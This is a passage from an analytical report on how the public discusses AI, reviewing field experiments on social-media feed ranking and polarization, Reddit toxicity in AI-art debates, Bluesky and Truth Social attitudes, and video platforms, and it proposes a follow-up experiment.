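The strongest objection to organised deliberation is that it may have little influence on policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how the United States, Australia and Colombia asked the public for written comments on AI. The three governments received 326, 510 and 73 submissions respectively, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to them. Organised deliberation might carry more weight than written comments, but this is not guaranteed. Colorado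 replaced its AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). This was seven months after Stanford's poll on the original law. Taiwan has a better record. Yang and Bachmann credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation since 2014, probably in part because ministries participate.

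Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly that could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments. This independence would make its framing easier to trust but leave it with no power to enforce its decisions. Governments could partly make up for this by promising in advance to answer each recommendation publicly and give reasons for any they reject.

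## Does changing the feed change people's attitudes?

A day of organised deliberation can change people's opinions about AI, but most people will encounter the subject only in a feed. Critics of engagement ranking think feeds also change opinions and make people dislike their opponents. The main evidence against them comes from a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Three newer field experiments suggest that feeds can change attitudes, though usually only slightly. All three concern American politics, and none reported a result on opinions about AI.

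Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to either the platform's ranked feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept the ranked feed but moved hostile political posts up or down (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*; final version published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Stray and colleagues tested their "Diverse Approval" feed alongside four others.

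| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Platforms | X | X | Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Period | Seven weeks in summer 2023 | Ten days in summer 2024, with altered feeds for seven | Six months around the 2024 election |
| Change to the feed | Ranked or chronological | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Five alternative rankings |
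| Policy opinions | Moved right when the algorithm went on, no comparable change when it went off | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| Feelings about the parties | No detectable change | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler towards the other party | Gap between the parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees are points on a feeling thermometer that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Turning the algorithm on and off

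When Gauthier and colleagues began their study, 76% of participants were using X's ranked feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to switch feeds and the rest to stay, so they could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. They paid participants to stick to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

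The next table shows how the four groups answered at the end. "Republican priorities" means the weight people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched to ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
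| Ranked, stayed | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, switched to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 percentage points and moved the other two answers somewhat further. Turning it off changed all three by about a point or less, which could easily be chance. After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on answered much like those who had used it all along. The size of the effects of turning it on is uncertain because only about 1,200 people did so. The 95% confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

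Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by the accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%), far fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%), and slightly more conservative posts. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% later followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed.

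Someone who discovers an activist through For You and follows them will keep seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off. The researchers checked what people who had turned the algorithm on would have seen in a chronological feed, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological feed. Long-time users of the ranked feed had presumably followed accounts this way years earlier, so turning the algorithm off left much of its influence in place.

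This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have already been different, for example in how much control they liked to have. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that personality might explain some of it. Opinions may also be slow to change. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky may need more than seven weeks without hostile posts to change their mind, whoever they follow.

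Any of these explanations would change what the 2020 experiments show, because those experiments also took ranking away from people who were used to it. They would show that removing a ranked feed doesn't quickly undo its effects, but not that the feed never had any.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post. Their browser extension sent the text of each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts that participants saw were hostile by this measure, or roughly one in ten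 of all posts.

The extension pushed hostile posts so far down one group's feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. It inserted extra hostile posts into another group's feed, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The team didn't delete any posts because, as one of the researchers told Northeastern University, doing so might raise concerns about censorship.

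At the end, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two results point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts cause hostile feelings, which makes a fluke less likely. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

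The reranking also affected people's moods while they were reading. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues sent that survey the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say whether the warmer feelings lasted.

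They also measured only people's feelings towards the other party. Affective polarization is the gap between those feelings and people's feelings towards their own party, so it doesn't shrink if people warm to both parties equally.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues measured the whole gap. They held a competition for ideas, chose three of the entries and added two rankings of their own:

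- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that Google's Perspective API scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that go against political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans.
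- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties to value.
- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, chosen to match the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own rankings. The table compares each alternative ranking with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the ranking had no effect. SD stands for standard deviation.

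| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
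| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Affective polarization fell slightly under every ranking, but the estimates are too imprecise to say which worked best. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect. It was the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, which rewards agreement across camps, but it relied on a model's predictions of approval rather than real approval. Promoting constructive posts had a clear effect only when the ranking also demoted toxic ones, which fits Piccardi and colleagues' results.

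The effects on time were small in minutes but not trivial as percentages. On their computers, people in the study spent about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. Their time on Facebook fell by about 7%, and their time on X rose by about 11%. Time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes, also about 11%. The result on X suggests that a less polarizing feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

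However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall. The surveys asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suspect that these posts displaced some political posts that users valued.

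Participants became slightly more trusting of other people, by 1.7 points out of 100. But Stray and colleagues found no overall effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Since they tested about ten outcomes, and one test in 20 comes out positive by chance, the drop in polarization would be fairly weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside Piccardi and colleagues' result.

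### How large are these effects?

A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If the altered feeds did nothing, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group 50% of the time. A drop in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations raises that to about 50.8%, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions when people turned the algorithm on. By the same calculation, a randomly chosen person who had switched would be more conservative than one who had not about 53.4% of the time.

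In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between people's feelings about the two parties was about 40 degrees on the feeling thermometer, and the new rankings reduced it by 1.5 degrees. The evidence for this reduction is weaker than for the change in the full index, which also includes how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. About half of the reduction seems to have come from people warming to the other party and half from people cooling toward their own party, though neither change was clear enough to count separately.

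Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in American polarization. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a drop of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because the gap grows slowly and most of it would remain.

Small effects can still matter if a platform changes the feed for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their extension, which didn't work on phones and gave people who post no reason to write differently. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

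### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Gauthier and colleagues report that turning the algorithm on didn't affect an index of partisanship and affective polarization, but their published figures are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.03 standard deviations. That is roughly the size of the decrease that Stray and colleagues detected with a larger sample. The comparison is rough because the two indexes aren't identical, but the effects could be nearly the same size even though only one team detected one.

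The size of the change to the feed probably matters too. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained moderately more partisan hostility than a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of hostile posts from view, and they recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. Their change would likely have a larger effect on feelings.

Opinions and feelings also seem to respond to different changes in the feed. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users' opinions moved toward the activists' views. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility users saw, and users' feelings about the other party changed. A ranking formula could therefore make users more conservative without making them angrier at Democrats, or make them less angry at the other party without changing their views on policy.

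### What happens to the debate as a whole

All three experiments measured individuals, but a new feed could change who hears whom without changing anyone's attitudes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) studied this with a simulation based on Twitter users' monthly retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022.

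The researchers' model first estimates how often each user sees posts from each politician or outlet, given the user's own habits, the habits of similar users and how often the account posts. It then estimates how likely the user is to retweet what they see. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers changed only the first step, so that users saw posts only from accounts they had retweeted the month before, and saw more from accounts that posted more.

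The debate became less segregated in every simulation in which all users had the chronological feed. Modularity, the measure of segregation, fell by 0.11. It is high when politicians and outlets form clusters that each have their own audience. Users also spread their retweets over more accounts, though they retweeted about 1.5 fewer posts a month on average. When only a tenth of users had the chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations.

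This result means that the null results on attitudes don't settle whether a chronological feed improves debate, but a model is weaker evidence than a field experiment. Users in the model can never start retweeting an account they didn't retweet the month before, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to new accounts. The model also tracked real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. By contrast, the chronological version of Larooij and Törnberg's artificial platform did not reduce segregation, although they measured whom users followed and not whose posts they shared.

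### Would a feed change opinions about AI risk?

Opinions on AI may well change more easily than feelings about political parties, since fewer people have settled views on AI. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views about policies and current events, which they suggest may be less rigid than party loyalty. At Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, the people who knew least about the arguments raised their estimates of extinction risk the most. A feed full of warnings might have a similar effect on newcomers, though a post takes seconds to read and the talk lasted most of an hour.

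Ordinary users probably see few posts about AI risk. About a third of the posts Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw were political, and a subject that made up one post in a hundred would have much less chance to persuade anyone. Existing sympathies may also matter. The rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues found seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If feeds mostly strengthen people's existing leanings, someone with no leaning on AI may scroll past posts from both sides.

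Even if a feed moves opinions on AI, these experiments don't show which way. The shift on X was toward conservative views because the algorithm promoted conservative posts. No comparable audit shows whether X promotes warnings about extinction or attacks on the people who make them.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the accounts people follow, changing the ranking before people choose whom to follow could have a much larger effect than changing it afterwards. Suppose someone became curious about AI in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation thread was spreading widely, and followed five accounts that For You recommended. If all five were accelerationists, that person would keep seeing accelerationist posts for years, even in a chronological feed.

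The results on feelings are harder to apply to AI, because most people have no feelings about accelerationists to measure. Among those who already argue about AI, a ranking that demoted insults might well reduce hostility by a couple of degrees, but that wouldn't necessarily improve their reasoning. In the study by Stray and colleagues, affective polarization fell, but there was no detectable change in participants' answers to empathy questions, such as whether they found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view.

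Other research suggests that warmer feelings may not bring the expected benefits. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, a review, describes an experiment in which people played a money game with someone they believed to be a generous supporter of the other party. They liked that party more afterwards, but laboratory studies of this kind find no direct effect on people's commitment to democratic norms. Someone who fears extinction from AI could likewise come to like accelerationists without understanding why accelerationists disagree with them.

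### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions with the browser extensions they already have. They would recruit X users, some new to the subject and some who already argue about it, and randomly give each person one of four feeds:

- posts in X's own order
- posts in chronological order
- X's order with insults about AI moved down
- X's order with posts that give reasons about AI moved up

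Every feed should contain the same number of posts about AI risk, because people who see more of them could become more worried just from being reminded of the subject more often. After two months, the researchers would return half of each group to its original feed and leave the other half on its current one. If opinions stayed changed among people who had followed new accounts but moved back among those who hadn't, this would support Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, although people who follow new accounts may differ in other ways.

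The surveys should ask separately about present harms and extinction, and about specific policies such as licences for large models. They should also measure feelings towards the rival camps. To test reasoning, researchers could ask each participant to write the best case for the view they reject and name a fact that would change their own mind. People who hold the rejected view would then judge whether they recognised their own argument, without knowing which feed the writer had seen. None of the three experiments included such a test, which comes much closer to measuring productive disagreement than a feeling thermometer does.

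The cost of a study depends on how small an effect researchers want to detect. They would need about 1,100 people per feed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size Gauthier and colleagues found for opinions, and about 17,400 per feed for a shift of 0.03. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce both numbers. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment and got 3,739 responses to their final survey, or about $107 each. At that price, the smaller study would cost roughly $470,000 and the larger one more than $7 million. Recruiting enough people quickly for the larger study might also be impossible, since Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and think they used up most of the market research industry's capacity for several weeks.

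Even the larger study would not show how the people who write posts respond to a new ranking, because they would still be writing for X's usual one. To find out whether people argue differently when a feed rewards posts that give reasons, researchers would have to randomize whole communities. For instance, with the moderators' agreement, they could randomly assign 50 of 100 forums that discuss AI to adopt the new ranking, then have coders score a sample of posts from all 100 before and after the change. This would test the critics' claim that engagement ranking changes what people write, which none of the three experiments was designed to do.

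## Does the platform or its membership explain how AI is discussed?

Researchers compare existing forums because nobody has yet randomized whole forums to test what makes people argue better about AI. The share of toxic posts is about seven times as high in some Reddit communities as in others. Bluesky users mostly ridicule warnings about AI that some Truth Social users take seriously.

Platforms may differ in how their users discuss AI because of their software and rules, or because different people joined. The studies of AI discussion are all observational, so they can't separate these explanations. Membership looks like the better explanation of what people on a platform think about AI, but design could still explain a good deal of how they argue, especially if it includes the rules that local moderators set.

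### Reddit's fight over AI

Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits. Users create and moderate them and write their rules, but Reddit's administrators can step in or close one. Members mostly write under pseudonyms and at any length. Others reply in threads and vote posts up or down. Because every subreddit runs on the same software, large differences between them must come from something else, such as their members, topics or moderators.

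For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to oppose, support or argue about AI. The other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general. The researchers dropped deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words of text. They then had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge the toxicity of the remaining 336,000 or so, using Perspective API's definition.

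| Type of community | Posts judged | Toxic | Main target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support or use AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All 21 together | 64,776 | 30.0% | |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The model makes mistakes, but the gap between 30.0% and 4.4% is reliable. Three people labelled a random sample of about 380 posts from each group, and their labels imply rates of 27.5% and 1.8%, a slightly wider gap.

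The differences among pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities are much less reliable. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% for the other three pro-AI communities combined. The pro-AI rate in the table therefore mostly reflects r/DefendingAIArt and doesn't show that AI's supporters in general are ruder than its opponents.

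People in communities devoted to arguing about AI mostly attack each other, while people in general communities mostly attack AI and the companies that sell it. Some smaller anti-AI communities are exceptions. In r/clankers, named after an insult for robots, 84% of toxic posts attack AI systems.

### A quarrel about art

Much of this fight is about AI images. Of the posts in the 21 subreddits, 37% came from communities with "art" or "artist" in their names, and people also argue about art in the more general ones. In one toxic post, a user called AI's critics "clueless fools" who don't know how much manual control goes into AI images. The dispute is over present harms, such as companies training models on artists' work without permission and artists losing commissions.

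r/AIDangers supplied only 2.3% of the posts. Zhang and colleagues considered r/ControlProblem, a community about keeping advanced AI under control, but excluded it because it fell outside broad public discussion of AI. Their figures therefore provide very little evidence about how people on Reddit argue about extinction. The researchers also stopped collecting posts about three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, so the figures can't show whether the attention it drew changed the conversation.

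Arguments about AI art may well be nastier than arguments about extinction. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators has a personal grievance, and can find people on the same site who boast about using them. Few people have a comparable grievance about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But someone who believes AI researchers are endangering everyone's children also has a strong reason to be angry with them.

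### What could explain the gap on Reddit?

Subreddits share the same site-wide software, so it can't explain why one group of them is so much more toxic than another. But their purposes differ. Many people go to r/ChatGPT to ask how to use a product or complain that it can't do arithmetic, which gives them little reason to insult anyone, while people go to r/aiwars to argue.

Moderation may also contribute. About 31% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues collected from general communities were missing their text or author because someone had removed or deleted them, compared with 8% in communities devoted to the fight over AI. If moderators of r/ChatGPT removed a lot of insults, that explains some of the calm there. But removals could explain the whole gap in toxicity only if nearly 60% of the missing posts were toxic. That seems unlikely, since moderators of very large forums also spend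 much of their time on spam and repeated questions.

The share of toxic posts also stayed fairly steady as the number of posts grew. The 21 communities had 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026, yet from 2024 onwards the monthly toxic share stayed between 27% and 35%. In March 2025, when people posted huge numbers of AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts more than doubled and the toxic share hardly changed. The newcomers may have been as combative as the existing members, which would be an effect of membership, or they may have copied the tone they found, which would be an effect of local norms. The figures fit both explanations equally well.

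Moderators also decide who the members are. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't use a bot to ban members of anti-AI communities. Users on the pro-AI side have also called for coordinated voting and for reporting their opponents to Reddit's administrators. If a community bans everyone who disagrees, its one-sided membership is partly a result of its rules. It is therefore slightly misleading to ask whether the platform or its membership explains how AI is discussed, because a platform's design can affect discussion by changing who the members are.

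Zhang and colleagues read only posts, not the comments beneath them, where most of the arguing on Reddit takes place. They also left out images, and about half of the posts they collected from the 21 communities had no text. They did not measure whether people gave reasons.

### Bluesky and Truth Social

In the post by Brooks and Dupuis, Dupuis compared Bluesky and Truth Social, which each have about two million daily users, as stand-ins for the American left and right. Dupuis collected roughly 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts containing AI keywords, then removed those that weren't really about the technology. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per site. Dupuis grouped similar claims, kept 30 topics that interested people on both sites, and had GPT-5 list where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

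The clearest disagreements were these:

- **What AI can do.** Bluesky users largely saw AI as hype, "slop" and a financial bubble. Some Truth Social users agreed, but others took its abilities more seriously.
- **Safety warnings.** Bluesky users mostly ridiculed them. Dupuis found good-faith references on Truth Social to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, and only hate for them on Bluesky.
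- **Using AI.** People on Bluesky often treated it as a moral failing. People on Truth Social were more curious, and some wanted "politically neutral" AI tools.

Users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires, feared surveillance by governments and companies, and worried about deepfakes and about AI making people stupider. These concerns are mostly about present harms, so a politician would win support from both groups more easily by addressing them than by warning about extinction.

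A reader disputed the post's claim that 64% of Bluesky claims about AI were "very negative", against 15% on Truth Social. The reader said the post's own graph showed 64% of Bluesky's claims as "somewhat negative" and only 15% as "very negative", which would make strongly negative claims more common on Truth Social. Dupuis called this a good point but didn't say which version was right. Dupuis was more confident that Bluesky had hardly any positive posts about AI, having struggled to find any even in a manual search.

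Dupuis described the work as exploratory and fairly low-effort, and trusted the Truth Social data less. GPT-5 sometimes misread jokes and sarcasm, and cited posts as evidence for the opposite of what their authors meant. The method also favours common ground, because a subject that only one site's users cared about would have dropped out before the comparison. The 30 shared topics contained 3,460 of the 20,000 posts.

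The contrast between Bluesky and Truth Social seems to come mainly from their members. Both sites are modelled on Twitter, with short posts, followers and reposts, and a chronological or custom feed would not lead people to think AI is overhyped. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites an analysis of about five million Bluesky users whose networks and habits looked very similar to those of Twitter users. Mehmetcik also expects people with different backgrounds to talk differently on the same software.

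Design may matter more for how quickly an opinion spreads or how harshly people express it. Dupuis didn't measure either.

### Different groups on one platform

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) holds the platform constant by comparing groups within Bluesky. The groups were found through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users put together for newcomers to follow. Six groups were connected with AI, including 2,398 artists who reject it, 1,826 AI researchers, 588 anti-AI activists and 349 pro-AI activists. Another eleven came from academic fields such as physics and economics.

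The researchers then looked at how each group reacted to one event, the release in January 2025 of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. A user becomes "infected" by posting about DeepSeek and "recovers" after 24 hours without another such post. Users who haven't yet posted join in at this rate:

rate = (spreading rate × number of accounts they follow that are discussing DeepSeek) + outside rate

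The first part represents people who pick up the subject from accounts they follow, and the second represents people who react directly to the news. Some groups reacted strongly to the news but didn't spread the subject much among themselves. These differences arose among people using the same site in the same week, and a total for all of Bluesky would have hidden them.

This modestly supports the view that membership matters. But people tend to follow others like themselves, so two economists who read the same newspaper a few hours apart can look as if one influenced the other. Bluesky users also choose their own feeds, so members of different groups may not have seen the same posts. The model also counts posts that mention DeepSeek the same way whether they are careful analyses or jokes.

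### What people see on TikTok and YouTube

*Memes > Doom* analyzes about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, which together had more than two billion views. The researchers searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos, and used language models to classify them as embracing or resisting AI. Videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one.

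The table gives the main subjects on each side, weighted by views:

| Videos that embrace AI | Share | Videos that resist AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and visual effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Lost jobs | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Extinction | 8% |
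| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Videos about extinction account for 8% of the critical videos' reach. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, they make up only about 2% of all views in the sample. Many of the popular ones were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures, or summaries of their opinions, so the specialists' argument reaches these sites in a reduced form. Some users add their own interpretations, including one whose video warned that AI "can be very demonic".

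One reader objected that views aren't endorsement. A video with two million views counts as enthusiasm for AI even if its comments are full of complaints about slop. Creators may also make AI videos because they cost little to make, and platforms may show them whether or not users want them. Another reader doubted that a silly AI-generated meme expresses any opinion about AI. Without the memes, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 to 1, again assuming it holds for views.

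Art is prominent on Reddit as well as in these videos, although subreddits and ranked video feeds are designed very differently. This suggests that the interest in art comes from the users rather than the design. But nobody has measured all these platforms in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues chose their subreddits partly by searching for terms such as "AI art theft".

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. News articles and press releases were more likely to mention risks and to place them in a wider social context. TikTok videos and Reddit posts contained little about risks and more about mental health and consumers' needs.

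TikTok shows short videos in a ranked feed, while Reddit is built on written threads and votes, yet people mentioned risks at similarly low rates on both. Ordinary people make most of the content on both platforms, whereas professionals write press releases and news, so who is speaking may matter more here than the format. The risks were mostly wrong or unreliable answers from chatbots, and people may discuss extinction differently.

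### Do people argue better on Reddit than on X?

Researchers have compared Reddit and X on subjects other than AI, and their results appear to conflict. According to a Rutgers summary, Sarah Shugars and Eunbin Ha studied conversations on both platforms about the 2022 US midterm elections, the invasion of Ukraine, and children and childcare. They used software to estimate how toxic and varied the conversations were, then read a selection closely. Conversations on X were almost all hostile. Reddit was "hardly perfect", but its users regularly engaged with people they disagreed with.

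Shugars and Ha credit Reddit's design, which lets readers see a whole conversation instead of single posts and gives them a sense of community through subreddits. X is good at spreading a message widely, which has helped social movements but makes it harder to exchange views. This explanation is plausible for discussions of AI too. If someone on X reposts only the most alarming sentence of a long argument about extinction, thousands of people may answer that sentence without seeing the reasoning behind it.

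In *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about Reddit. They collected 86.7 million tweets and 4.7 million Reddit comments containing terms such as "fact check" and "fake news", and analysed those about the 2016 and 2020 US elections and the QAnon conspiracy theory. On Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1, typical toxicity on Twitter was about 0.15 around the 2016 election and 0.25 around the 2020 election, while on Reddit it was about 0.30 both times.

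There are several reasons to distrust this gap. Xu and colleagues combined all of each user's text into one block before scoring it. On both sites, users with more varied vocabulary got higher toxicity scores, and Reddit users had more varied vocabulary, so some of the gap may come from how much people wrote. The Twitter timeline also came from retweets, which repeat other people's posts, while Reddit's came from comments. And many people write "fake news" to insult a newspaper rather than to debunk a claim.

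Xu and colleagues also report that toxicity fell as users received more replies, and fell faster on Reddit, which they take as a sign that its communities and moderators restrain people. But toxicity would probably appear to fall even if replies had no calming effect, because the researchers plotted the *highest* toxicity score among users with each number of replies. Few people receive hundreds of replies, and the highest score in a small group tends to be lower than in a large one. One vicious reply also counts for less in a block of a hundred replies than in a block of two.

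The two studies could both be right, because Shugars and Ha looked for people who engage with their opponents, while Xu and colleagues looked for rude words. A Reddit thread in which two people swear at each other about AI but work out that they disagree about one forecast would rate well in the first study and badly in the second.

### Like-minded and mixed communities

Reddit's communities also differ in ways that an average for the whole platform doesn't show. In *Shades of incivility in Reddit*, Salgado, Fernández-García and Biscaia studied 3,158 comments about immigration from American and British users in 2019 and 2020. Trained coders read the comments and found attacks on people, groups or institutions in 23.7% of those from subreddits with a declared political identity, such as r/Conservative, and 12.1% of those from mixed subreddits, such as r/politics.

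People in like-minded communities mostly attacked those who weren't there, such as minorities, politicians and opponents. In mixed communities they were more likely to attack each other. About half of the reactions to attacks in the surrounding comments were disapproving and just over a third were supportive, and the pattern was similar in both types of community. Subreddits with written rules against incivility had about as much of it as those without. But Salgado and colleagues recorded only whether the rules existed, not whether moderators enforced them, so this result doesn't show whether moderation reduces incivility.

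The AI figures are weak evidence of the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found a lower toxic share in mixed communities than in pro-AI or anti-AI ones. Neither study shows that mixing people makes them politer. Only about 230 of the immigration comments came from like-minded communities, and the mixed group included places such as r/ukvisa, where people ask for help with paperwork. Combative people may also prefer like-minded communities.

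### How different members can imitate a design effect

Suppose there are only two kinds of people. Calm people write toxic posts 2% of the time and combative people 42% of the time, wherever they are. If combative people write 6% of the posts in one community and 70% in another, the toxic shares will be:

- first community: (94% × 2%) + (6% × 42%) = 4.4%
- second community: (30% × 2%) + (70% × 42%) = 30%

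These are the rates that Zhang and colleagues found, even though design has no effect on anyone's behaviour in this invented case. The same rates could arise if both communities had identical members but one had a rule or habit that made people ruder. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the totals alone.

Researchers often try to account for differences in membership by adjusting for age, education or party. This helps only with traits they have recorded, which rarely include how much someone likes arguing with strangers. People who move to different platforms can differ even in recorded traits. *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* (2024) searched other sites for the usernames of X accounts and found that follower count predicted a move to Truth Social more strongly than a move to Threads or Mastodon.

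Differences between forums may also come from the topics they discuss. *Why They Disagree* (2025) pairs recorded optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI risk from different speakers and counts the points at which they diverge. Extinction was the most polarized subject, with about 2.1 such points per pair, compared with 0.7 for jobs and 0.4 for human relationships. A forum where people mostly discuss extinction could therefore look more divided than one where they mostly discuss jobs, even with the same members and software. A fair comparison would first match posts by subject.

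### Following the same people across platforms

One way to separate the effect of a platform from that of its membership is to compare what the same people post on different platforms. Peña-Fernández and colleagues found that 99% of about 2,000 Twitter users who had opened Mastodon accounts were still tweeting in the month afterwards, so many people evidently have accounts on two differently designed sites at once. Researchers can find these people through links in their profiles, posts that mention their other accounts, or software that matches accounts. *The Emergence of Threads* (2024) lists earlier studies that used these methods.

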